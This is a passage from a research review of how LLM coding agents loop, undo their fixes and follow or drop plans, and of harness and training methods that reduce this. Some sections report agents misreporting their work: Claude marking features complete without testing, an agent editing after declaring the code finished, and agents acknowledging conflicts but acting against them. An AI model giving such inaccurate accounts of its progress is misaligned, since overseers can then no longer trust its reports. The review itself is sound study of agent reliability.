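Computer scientists studied this question long before language models existed. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared "bold" agents, which finished a plan before reconsidering it, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when their simulated world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed quickly. A bold agent saves the time reconsidering takes, but it may carry on with a plan that no longer works.

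Each time a language model reconsiders a decision, noise can also lead it to reverse that decision. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested how often an agent should plan, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B. The agent played Crafter, a survival game, and searched for a target in a graph where it could see only the nearby nodes. It wrote a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. In both environments, it did best at an intermediate frequency. In the graph search, it backtracked most when it planned at every step.

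Paglieri and colleagues describe the harm from too much replanning as an instability cost:

$$C_{\text{noise}} = k \cdot f_p \cdot (1 - \bar{Q}_p)$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the agent plans, $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans on a scale where 1 is perfect, and $k$ is a constant. The formula gives a high value when the agent often writes poor plans. This resembles the noise model, in which frequent comparisons lead to more switches without better choices. However, the formula is only conceptual, and the researchers didn't measure this value directly. They also note that frequent planning lengthens the context, which could separately make the agent worse.

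Telling the model to plan "only when necessary" did not work reliably, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for the length of its plans. The trained model scored slightly higher in Crafter than the untrained 70B model (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens.

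Later work suggests that how often an agent should replan depends on how much it learns along the way. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* found that on well-defined data tasks, agents that planned the whole sequence of tool calls and replanned only when needed were as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, and used fewer tokens.

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents revised their plans after exploring a website. The share of ordinary-language plans that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, but the agents completed more of their subgoals. These changes were often improvements because the agents had learned what the site allowed them to do.

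### Asking for another fix without a test

Replanning is harder to justify when the agent has learned nothing new. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied an extreme case in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*. They repeatedly asked a model to fix any bugs in 800 C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some not. Each request contained only the current program, without earlier versions, test results or the problem it was meant to solve.

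The researchers measured a *damage rate*, the chance that a correct program was wrong after the next round, and a *repair rate*, the chance that a wrong program became correct. The table shows the results at temperature zero for runs that started with a correct program.

| Model | Type of edit | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One bug at a time | 0.424 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole program | 0.099 | 0.016 |
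| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One bug at a time | 0.293 | 0.062 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole program | 0.165 | 0.040 |

The models could answer that there was no bug, but they often "fixed" correct code anyway. They had to guess what each program was for, so an agent that knows its task may make this mistake much less often. Both models are also far weaker than current frontier models.

Many runs ended in a cycle. In one example, Gemini removed "+ 1" from a formula for the length of a piece of text, then put it back in the next round. In both rounds, its explanation supported the version that the edit removed, so we can't tell from the explanations which version the model preferred.

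These cycles arose under greedy decoding, so random noise doesn't explain them. Once an earlier version returned, the same edits would repeat forever. The model's judgement of the formula depended on which version it was given.

Cycles were more common when the model fixed one bug at a time than when it rewrote the whole program. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that the model has learned one way to write a correct program and has trouble with a correct program written differently. When it rewrites the whole program, it can use its own version.

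*Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) didn't look for cycles, but it reports a result that fits this idea. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.1, solved more contest problems by writing a program from scratch than by repairing a faulty one, even when the faulty program was close to the human-corrected version.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to edit by changing its internal activations. A large enough change stopped it from editing at all, which preserved every correct program but left every wrong one unrepaired. A threshold for editing has the same limitation if the model can't distinguish wrong programs from correct ones.

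Loops that use tests avoid part of this problem. Reichmann, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, studied coding tools that run a compiler or tests after each attempt and pass any errors to the model. The first three or four repairs gave most of the improvement. These tools stop when the code passes, so the model isn't prompted to revise a solution that has already passed.

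### When does another revision do harm?

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, give a simple rule for when another revision is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the probability that the current program is correct, $\alpha$ the repair rate and $\beta$ the damage rate. One more revision changes the probability of a correct program by

$$(1-q)\alpha - q\beta$$

Another round does harm on average when $q$, the chance that the program is already correct, is greater than $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $\alpha$ is the repair rate and $\beta$ is the damage rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, with a repair rate of 0.041 and a damage rate of 0.424, this limit is about 0.09.

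Gao and colleagues also tested what happens when a harness forces a model to keep revising. They gave Qwen2.5-7B faulty Python functions to repair and made it revise each one three times. Before each revision, the model received an *execution trace*, a report of how many tests the code had passed and where it had failed.

The share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after the first revision to 67.3% after the second. By then, 84.7% of runs had produced a correct program at some point. These figures imply that the second revision repaired 4 of the 27 programs that were still wrong and broke 26 of the 123 that were right.

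Further revisions did not always lower the share of correct programs. When the only feedback was whether the tests had passed, 70.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision, 70.0% after the second and 72.0% after the third.

### Acting on an outdated test result

An agent may also undo a fix because its context contains an old test result. Gao and colleagues tested this by giving models already correct programs and different kinds of evidence, with the option to leave the code unchanged. Each model made 135 attempts with each kind of evidence.

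| Evidence given with a correct program | Programs broken by Qwen2.5-7B | Programs broken by Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Up-to-date trace | 5 | 4 |
| Trace from an earlier, faulty version | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Statement that no evidence was available | 0 | 10 |

One of the tasks involved a cipher that shifts each letter of a message by a fixed number of places. The old version shifted letters by 12, and the corrected version shifted them by 4. The old failure report was accurate about the old code but was presented as a description of the new code. When Qwen2.5-7B was given this report, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts.

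This agent can undo its own fix without any change in its preferences. Its goal is for the tests to pass, and its context wrongly indicates that they fail. A compacted history could have the same effect if the summary kept a failed test but omitted the later fix.

Outdated information doesn't explain all of the damage, since the 14B model also broke 17 programs after reading neutral text. It broke 34 with an outdated trace and 4 with a current one. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between 34 and 4 was statistically significant, but the difference between 34 and 17 was not. An outdated trace is therefore clearly worse than a current one, but it is less clear how much of the harm comes from the false information and how much from any long, unhelpful text.

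Gao and colleagues then tried a harness that rejected outdated evidence and accepted an edit only if it passed further tests. Qwen2.5-7B kept all 135 correct programs correct, compared with 122 in the ordinary harness. But it repaired only 93 of 135 faulty programs, compared with 100. The results are uncertain because the 13 correct programs that became faulty in the ordinary harness all came from three tasks.

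### Being asked to improve finished code

More capable agents also undo their own changes when a user keeps asking for improvements. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Codex and Claude Code on 60 Java codebases, most of them short programs that were already clean. A simulated user asked each agent ten times to refactor the code, that is, to improve its structure without changing what it does. The user never said what to change or why.

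The agents edited the code in 2,546 of 3,000 turns, although most of the measured improvement in quality came from the first turn. Jiang and colleagues call it *over-compliance* when an agent keeps editing to satisfy the request after the code no longer needs changes.

Some of the edits cancelled earlier ones. On the 50 short programs, GPT-5.4 added and later removed an average of 13.0 classes, methods or similar elements per program. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.7 and GPT-5.5 averaged 1.5. Restoring deleted elements was much less common. GPT-5.4-mini did it most often, an average of 1.32 times per program, while the two Claude models each averaged 0.02.

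Unlike the models in the bug-fixing experiment, these agents kept the conversation and their earlier explanations in context, so a missing record is an unlikely cause of the reversals. Jiang and colleagues also varied GPT-5.5's reasoning effort on a binary-search program and found that the agent removed and restored more code at higher effort. This counts against hasty judgment as the cause, though they tested only one program.

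The agents were also responding to a user who plainly wanted more changes. The researchers designed this user to be "semi-adversarial", so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would undo its work if it decided for itself when to stop. An agent may improve its work by removing an element it had added, for instance if the new version is simpler.

Some agents kept editing after declaring the code finished. On the ten larger projects, Claude Opus 4.8 changed the code in 71.7% of the turns where a keyword detector found text that appeared to say no change was needed. This could mean that it acted against its own judgement, but when Jiang and colleagues checked the detector, they counted a match in a turn with an edit as a false alarm. The 71.7% figure counts the same kind of turn as a contradiction. A turn where the agent wrote "the code is already well-structured" and then explained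 a small correction could be a false alarm or a real contradiction, so someone would have to read these turns to count the real contradictions.

### Noticing a conflict and carrying on

*Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) looked more directly for agents that act against their stated reasoning. An agent shows *strained coherence* if it explicitly acknowledges a conflict and then takes an action that doesn't resolve it. The definition excludes agents that respond to the conflict by gathering more information, arguing for one side or changing their plan.

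In one task, an agent had to work out which variables in a dataset influenced which others. According to the task, nothing influenced the variable U, but the agent's analysis produced two arrows pointing to U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the task, then reversed the arrows without checking whether its analysis was wrong. It failed the task.

Pandya and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for this pattern in 44 runs by an agent using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open model. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). With Gemma4-31B, 75% of flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

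These results don't show that strained coherence causes failure. As with loops, task difficulty could explain the gap, and the detector typically raised its first flag more than four-fifths of the way through a failed run. Counting words such as "but" and "however" separated successful runs from failed ones about as well as the detector did. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that their detector correctly identifies the pattern they defined.

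An unresolved conflict could still lead to reversals. If the agent reverses the arrows to satisfy the task but leaves its analysis unchanged, rerunning the analysis will produce the original arrows and the same conflict. An agent that always follows whatever it read last could then keep switching the arrows back and forth.

### When the task contradicts itself

Sometimes the task's own requirements conflict, and the agent can't resolve the conflict by reasoning better. Suppose the date-parser agent has to pass two tests. One requires the parser to reject 7.3.2026. The other requires the program to read that date correctly without any changes outside the parser. If the program reads every date through the parser, no design can pass both.

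Design A fails the first test because its parser is lax, and design B fails the second because it makes changes outside the parser. An agent that always tries to fix the failing test will therefore switch back and forth between them. This can happen even if the agent's judgement is steady, its record is complete and its preferences are consistent, because each design fails exactly one test.

A threshold for switching would stop the cycle but leave a test failing. The agent would do better to tell the user that the requirements conflict. Once it has enough information to see the conflict, further switching only wastes steps, even though the task caused the problem.

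The same cycle can occur when a solution exists, if the agent considers only one of the two tests at a time. Dropping one requirement would end the cycle in either case, so that experiment alone can't show whether the task or the agent causes the cycle. An experimenter also needs to check whether any program can pass both tests.

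## Do written plans and commitments keep an agent on course?

An agent that decides afresh at every step might reverse fewer of its choices if something made it give weight to its earlier decisions. People use plans for this, and many harnesses now give agents plans too.

### Why make a plan and stick to it?

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people need plans because they don't have the time or attention to weigh every option at every moment. Instead, they settle some questions in advance and base later choices on them. Once the date-parser agent has settled on design A, for example, it can write tests for A without asking at each step whether it will keep A.

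This only works if the plan resists reconsideration. Bratman allows for reopening plans, and he judges people's habits of reconsidering by how well those habits work in the long run. Someone with good habits will sometimes carry out a plan she would have dropped if she had reconsidered it, and Bratman doesn't consider this irrational.

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for a computer agent. A filter discards options that conflict with the current plan, and a second quick test lets the agent reconsider the plan when an option looks important enough. A language model has no such separate filter. It chooses each action based on its whole context, so a plan can keep the agent on course only if the plan's text influences that choice or the harness restricts what the agent can do.

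### Keeping a plan you would now rather drop

Edward McClennen defended a stronger kind of commitment, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person carries out the plan that was best at the start, even if she would now prefer to do something else.

The agent described earlier prefers design B to A, C to B, and A to C. In Gustafsson's upfront money pump, it gave up 5 steps to lock A because it predicted that it would otherwise end up with C. A resolute agent would plan to decline all three offers. At the last one it would keep A, despite preferring B, and so finish with A and all its steps. McClennen's main argument is that resolute agents do better by their own standards, since they don't have to give anything up to protect themselves against their own later choices.

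Gustafsson's objection rests on separability, the premise that only what the agent can still reach matters. By the last offer, the agent will keep the 5 steps whether it takes A or B. It prefers B, so it gains nothing by staying with A. If a defender says that the agent now prefers to keep its plan, then the agent is no longer choosing against its preferences.

Defenders of McClennen can reply that an agent that would take B at the last offer can predict this at the first, which is why it pays for the lock. Only an agent disposed to keep its plan can get A without paying. Gustafsson could accept that this disposition is useful and still deny that the final choice is rational. If resolute agents waste fewer steps on average, designers have a good reason to build them whether or not that choice is rational.

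In later work on temptation, Bratman took a position between the two. Roughly, you should keep to a plan if you would be glad afterwards that you had, and would regret dropping it. Suppose the date-parser agent prefers B only while it is reading A's code. Once it moves on to another file, it will prefer A again, so by this test it should keep A. The test doesn't help the agent with cyclic preferences, because that agent will still prefer B after it has kept A.

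### Reminders, reasons and locks

A written plan can influence an agent's next choice in different ways, which suit different causes of undone work.

| Effect of the plan | Example | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds the agent | A note that design A is finished and needs tests | A summary has dropped this fact |
| Gives it a reason | A note that B would change six files, or a user's instruction to keep A | The agent would otherwise misjudge the designs or see nothing to choose between them |
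| Removes options | The harness makes the parser's file read-only | The agent would switch anyway, because of copying, noise or conflicting preferences |

A lock works even if the model ignores its plan, but it also prevents the agent from correcting a mistake. Reminders and reasons leave the agent free to change course, but they work only if the model uses what it reads. Agents don't always do this. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, summaries that listed past actions barely reduced loops.

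Most plans in current harnesses are only reminders to the model. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) report in *From Plan to Action* that SWE-agent, OpenHands and other harnesses put a step-by-step plan in the model's standing instructions but don't enforce it.

Other harnesses have the model write and update its own plan. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025), Yichao Ji explains that the agent Manus rewrites a to-do file as it works. Each rewrite repeats the goal near the end of the context, where the model is less likely to overlook it.

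Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for projects too long for a single context window. The agent keeps a progress file and a list of features, all marked as failing at first. It also commits its work to version control, and each commit saves a copy of the code. The agent can still overwrite its files, but the saved copies make lost work easier to recover.

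### Do agents follow the plans they are given?

Liu and colleagues studied 21,120 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan had four phases: read the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. The researchers also tried removing the plan, changing its phases or their order, and repeating it every five steps.

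They scored how closely each run followed its plan with the formula

$$PC = (c \cdot o \cdot f)^{1/3}$$

where $c$ is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run and $o$ is the share that first appear in the right order. The third term, $f$, falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that are not in the plan. An agent that writes a test before reading any code, but otherwise keeps to the plan, has $c = 1$, $o = 3/4$ and $f = 1$, which gives a score of 0.91.

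Returning to an earlier phase does not affect the score. An agent could patch and check its code for fifty rounds and still score 1, and so could the date-parser agent that goes from A to B and back. The experiment therefore shows whether agents work in the prescribed order, but not whether they stick to their decisions.

All four models fixed fewer of the SWE-bench Verified bugs without the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the same workflow without being told to. Devstral-small also kept to its usual order of writing a test before patching the code, even when the plan put the patch first.

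Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success of all four models, but only DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on plan compliance. Higher compliance scores therefore can't explain the whole gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories.

Agents did worse overall with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. Some of this harm may have had little to do with planning. DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed tool calls on 349 tasks when the plan left out the reproduction test, and on 413 tasks when the plan merely added a summary of the changes at the end.

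### What happens when the plan leaves the context?

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) tested whether an agent with a shortened history does better if it keeps its plan. An agent using Llama-3.1-70B made 150 attempts at simulated household tasks under each of four conditions.

| What the agent kept in context | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
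| The same, plus its plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of its plan | 24.7% |

Shortening the history more than halved the success rate, and restoring the plan did not help. The last three rows differ by only a few runs, and Mehta and Datta give no margins of error because they no longer have the results for individual tasks. In a separate test on 30 tasks, repeatedly putting the plan back into the context changed the number of tasks solved by at most one.

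Chen and colleagues cite an earlier version of this paper as evidence that removing plans from the context sharply hurts performance. That version's online summary, under the title *Plans Don't Persist* (2026), does claim that agents rely on the plan staying in their context. But the shortened histories also lacked most of the agent's actions and observations. The agent may have known that it had to heat an egg, for example, but not which cupboards it had already searched. Mehta and Datta now say that the drop in performance can't be attributed to losing the plan.

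To measure how much the plan affected the model's internal state, they also replayed the same actions with and without the exchange in which the agent wrote its plan, and compared the model's activations before each new action. On a scale where 0 means no difference in direction, the average distance was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second.

Even at the second action, the plan could still influence the model indirectly, because both histories by then contained an action and reasoning that the agent had produced with the plan in its context. The pattern didn't hold in a small test of Qwen3-32B, where the difference grew over the run.

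### Which parts of the record are worth keeping?

A plan may be more useful as part of a fuller record. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, looked for the form of compaction that best preserved an agent's accuracy. The best versions kept:

- the user's task, almost word for word
- what the agent was doing and what it intended to do next
- a plan that broke the task into parts
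- the conditions for calling the task finished
- any facts or file locations needed for the remaining work

Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries worked less well because they covered the whole history evenly and gave too much space to whatever the agent had repeated. After a loop, such a summary could draw the agent's attention back to the repeated action. They give no figures for individual items, so we can't tell how much the plan contributed.

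They did measure how well the whole record worked. In the most extreme test, the harness discarded the conversation after every action and gave the model only the task and an updated record. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Full history | Record rewritten after every action |
|---|---|---|
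| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% |

These agents did about as well with a short written record as with their full history, while the household agent did badly with its plan and four messages. This could be because Belcak and colleagues used much stronger models, which kept updating the record, and because files also preserved much of their agents' work.

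Belcak and colleagues didn't count loops, and similar success rates can hide repeated work. They also tested less frequent compaction, which began at around 12,000 tokens in the tightest setting. On SWE-bench Verified, that setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average conversation length from 22,000 to 36,000 tokens per task, and its longest from 173,000 to 605,000. Some of the increase comes from restating the task and the record after each compaction, but some may come from redoing work. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 48,000 to 34,000 tokens in the same setting.

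### Saving a correct patch

A harness could also protect an agent's work directly by saving a *checkpoint*, a copy of the code that later edits can't change. Kim and colleagues argue for checkpoints based on the five lost patches that matched the reference, all of which passed the official tests.

This shows that the agents lost working fixes, but not that a harness could have saved those fixes. Kim and colleagues found them by comparing edits with the reference patch, which a harness in real use doesn't have, and they did not run any agent with checkpoints. They estimate that checkpoints could rescue at most 30 runs of this type, less than 1% of the 3,500 SWE-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified.

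In real use, Kim and colleagues would freeze an edit once it passes the project's existing tests. But those tests often miss the bug the agent has to fix, so an edit could pass them without fixing anything. Yang and colleagues found that the agent's own tests are unreliable too. In their experiment, freezing changed patches at the first pass would have hurt Qwen3.6-27B on balance and helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

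A harness could instead save the patch and let the agent continue. That keeps both versions available, but something still has to choose between them at the end.

Kim and colleagues also tried a milder intervention that doesn't need the reference patch. They ran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks again, and whenever it opened a file that at least three of six other models had also viewed, the harness marked the file as relevant. GPT-5's success rate rose from 66.0% to 69.0%. It solved 39 tasks it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. A difference this large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.08).

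The gain was 4.6 points (p < 0.001) when the harness used the reference patch to choose the files. The other models' choices were less reliable, and only 52.4% of the confirmations were for a file that the reference patch changes. Both versions gave GPT-5 a reason to keep working in a particular file, but neither protected the edits it made. The results therefore support telling an agent where to look more than they support making it stick to a decision.

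### When a plan does harm

Commitment, like a high threshold for switching, makes an agent slower to leave a bad initial choice. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs only when it worked without the plan. Repeated runs showed that many of these cases were due to chance, leaving between 4 and 16 per model.

In the cases the researchers read, the plan contributed to a loop. It included a step to write a test that reproduced the bug, and the agent wrote an incorrect one. The agent then kept patching the code and failing its own test. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. Liu and colleagues warn that the model might have remembered the fix from its training data. Either way, a wrong test can keep an agent looping, because a correct patch may never pass it.

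An old plan can also return after the agent has finished with it. *Old "Plans" Keep Re-Appearing in Chat ("Plan Mode" + Agent Mode)* (2026), a user's bug report about the coding tool Cursor, describes a conversation that Cursor had summarised 10 to 15 times. An out-of-date plan came back every 6 to 10 messages, and the user could find no way to mark it as resolved. Another report, *Agent stuck referencing stale, completed plans*, describes an agent that offered to continue an unrelated plan file when the user typed "continue", despite a rule against using such files. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the problem is.

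Such a plan could make an agent reopen a settled subgoal. If the date-parser agent planned to replace A with B but later decided to keep A, the old plan would give it a reason to start the replacement again, even if its preferences hadn't changed.

A task list can also mislead an agent when it shows unfinished work as done. Anthropic reports that Claude tended to mark features as complete without testing them properly, and that in later sessions it sometimes saw the progress so far and declared the whole project finished. After compaction, a false entry may be the only record the agent has of that step. The agent will then leave the work undone if it trusts the list, or recheck everything if it has learned not to.

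## Which changes to harness, decoding or training reduce loops?

Plans and checkpoints protect decisions that an agent has made, but they do little to stop it from making the same call again. To reduce repeated calls, developers can have the harness intercept them, change what the model reads, restrict what it can write, or train the model.

### Stopping and blocking repeats

The simplest safeguard is a limit on a run's turns, time or cost. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) notes that mainstream agent frameworks already offer such limits. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when a run exceeds its maximum number of turns. A limit caps the waste, but it doesn't get the agent out of the loop, and it can end a long run that is going well.

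A loop detector can intervene earlier. OpenHands' detector triggers after four identical action-observation pairs, which allows most justified repeats but misses short loops. For example, it would not have caught the CodeGym agent that searched three times for the same unvisited server.

The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares each call with the last 20 and warns the model about a repeat. If the repeat continues, the agent pauses to ask the user. *CANDID* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer screen, also checks for repeating cycles of two to four actions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a guard that can catch a repeat in new wording. When an agent submits three or more answers in a row, the guard ends the run if GPT-4o-mini judges that they all mean the same thing.

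Detecting a loop helps only if the harness then responds in a useful way. Chen and colleagues tried several responses on Qwen3-8B, using the 300 CodeGym tasks with compaction at 4,096 tokens. They also tried two changes to decoding.

| Change | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Block repeated calls | 46.7% (including blocked calls) | 25.3% | 14.7 |
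| Ask a stuck agent to critique itself | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 |
| Remind a stuck agent | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| End the run when the agent is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 |
| Raise the temperature to 0.7 | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 |
| Penalise repeated tokens | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |

The blocker stops a repeated call from running and returns the earlier result with a warning. With it on, only 5.7% of runs contained a loop among the calls that ran. But the agent still proposed a call it had already run in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Some of those calls might have returned something new, so these figures may overstate pointless repetition, but they show that the blocker did not make the agent less likely to try repeating a call. It also saved no tokens, because the model still wrote every blocked call in full.

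The two decoding changes came with more loops and more solved tasks. Each result comes from a single pass over the tasks, so a gain of four points could be due to chance.

Reminders did better in *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that runs genetic-sequencing software with an open model. When the agent repeated a call, the harness told it to write its summary, and the loop stopped in 12 of 14 cases. This agent tended to loop after it had finished its work, whereas the CodeGym agent often still had to work out what to do next. We also don't know how many of the 14 loops would have ended without a reminder. The paper's controlled test doesn't resolve this, because it used a simulated model that was certain to respond to a reminder.

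### Removing a step and sending a message

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that updates its Graphectory graph while SWE-agent works. It checks for cycles of actions, skipped phases such as submitting a patch without testing it, and long stretches in one phase without progress. When it finds a cycle or a skipped phase, it replaces the latest thought, action and observation in the trajectory with a message to the agent. For a cycle, the message is an instruction to summarise what is failing and choose one decisive next step.

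They tested the monitor on the 86 tasks where such problems had recurred when they reran the agent.

| Model | Tasks | Solved without monitor | Solved with monitor | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% | 35.3% | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% | 21.7% | 41.4 | 28.3 |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% | 17.8% | 99.5 | 39.6 |

The monitor added less than 10 milliseconds of overhead. The gains of 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points amount to about ten extra tasks, and the scoring favoured the monitor. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in all of the two or three reruns that showed the problem. The monitored agent seems to have had one run per task. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time will solve it twice in a row only 9% of the time, so this difference in scoring could produce a gain of 21 points even if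 the monitor had no effect.

Every run without the monitor contained a cycle, compared with at most 8.9% of runs with it. But the monitor also deletes from the graph any step that completes a cycle, so part of this drop may come from the way Liu and colleagues count cycles.

### Changing the record of a failed call

Removing a repeated call from the context might help because the model can no longer copy its text. Gumaan tested this on the small models that had become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. He replaced the failed call with a short description, such as a statement that an attempt to create a calendar event failed because an argument was badly formatted. Across six models, this removed 76% of the increase in the failed call's log-probability. On two of the models, a note saying only that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing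 the call's text rather than from the explanation.

Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on this log-probability. The failed call was still in the context, where the model could copy it.

Gumaan also banned repeats of failed calls at the decoder, the part of the program that selects each token. If the model has written all of a failed call except its last token, the decoder gives that token a probability of zero. A corrected call usually starts the same way as the failed one, so banning the first token, though simpler, would rule out both.

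He then let Qwen2.5-0.5B act freely on 24 tasks at temperature zero, with up to six steps each.

| What the harness did | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the standard record | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Added a "do not repeat" instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced failed calls with descriptions | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Banned failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
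| Used both descriptions and the ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted failed calls (clean restart) | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With so few tasks, only the larger differences are reliable. The ban clearly reduced repeats, while the clean restart clearly increased them because it restores the context that produced the failed call. The restart might do less harm at higher temperatures. Gumaan concludes that the context must change after a failure, but not by adding the failed call to it.

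The instruction did not reliably reduce repeats, but the agent solved four more tasks with it, a statistically significant difference. Gumaan has no explanation for this gain.

The ban had almost no downside, but it didn't help the agent solve more tasks. In the run where the agent had repeatedly tried to save a distance in miles, the ban stopped it from writing the same call again. The agent then added pieces of the error message to the call as an extra argument, and kept failing until it ran out of steps. The model also wrote ordinary prose instead of a call in 18% of its actions, which a better record can't fix. These results come from one very small model, so they are weak evidence of how the same changes would affect a frontier agent.

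### Writing better summaries

For loops that start after compaction, developers can improve the prompt that produces the summary. Min and colleagues did this without training any model. They reused their AppWorld test, in which the agent continues from the same point with either the old context or a new summary $s$, and scored the summary by

$$Q(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_{\text{old}}] - \mathbb{E}[G_{s}]$$

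where $G$ is the number of the agent's next few actions that fail or repeat an earlier call. If the agent averages 0.5 such actions with the old context and 1.5 with the summary, the summary scores −1.

Min and colleagues generated three summaries at each of 12 compactions and kept the best and worst of each set. A language model read these pairs and wrote five new compaction prompts. The agent then attempted each development task twice with each prompt, and Min and colleagues chose the prompt with which it solved the most tasks both times.

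On 168 other tasks, MiniMax-M3 succeeded 71.4% of the time with the best existing prompt, 77.1% with the new prompt and 85.7% with the full history. The new prompt raised Kimi-K2.7-Code's success rate from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above its 82.7% with the full history.

The new prompt needs no extra model calls during a run, but finding it requires an environment that developers can restore to the same state many times. The main results measure success and steps, not repeated calls, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less repetition. The score doesn't count mistakes that cause neither an error nor a repeat, such as sending the wrong amount of money. Min and colleagues tested the method only on AppWorld.

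### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues' training method, DeLoop, changes the model itself. It uses the agent's past runs to build pairs of actions, one to avoid and one to prefer. For each exact repeat, a program looks for the first later action that is neither a repeat nor the same call. In the run with the unvisited server, the agent eventually marked the server as visited, so the program pairs this action with the repeated search. The program attaches the context from just before the repeat to both actions.

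If the agent never gets out of the loop, there is no pair. The program works without information about whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the pairs came from failed runs.

The model then learns from the pairs through *direct preference optimisation*, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

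Here $x$ is the context, $y^+$ is the preferred action and $y^-$ is the repeat. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the repeat, so training can reduce the loss just by making the repeat less likely. Training made the repeats much less likely and the preferred actions slightly less likely.

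The table shows results with compaction before and after training.

| Model | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% → 26.0% | 49.7% → 55.3% | 19.2 → 15.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% | 13.5 → 8.8 |

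On a separate set of 128 tasks, training Qwen3-8B on random pairs of actions from its own runs left its loop rate at 69.5%, while training on a similar number of loop pairs reduced it to 9.4%. The method requires thousands of pairs and access to the model's weights, but it left Qwen3-8B's scores on general coding and instruction-following tests almost unchanged.

### Are loops a symptom or a cause of failure?

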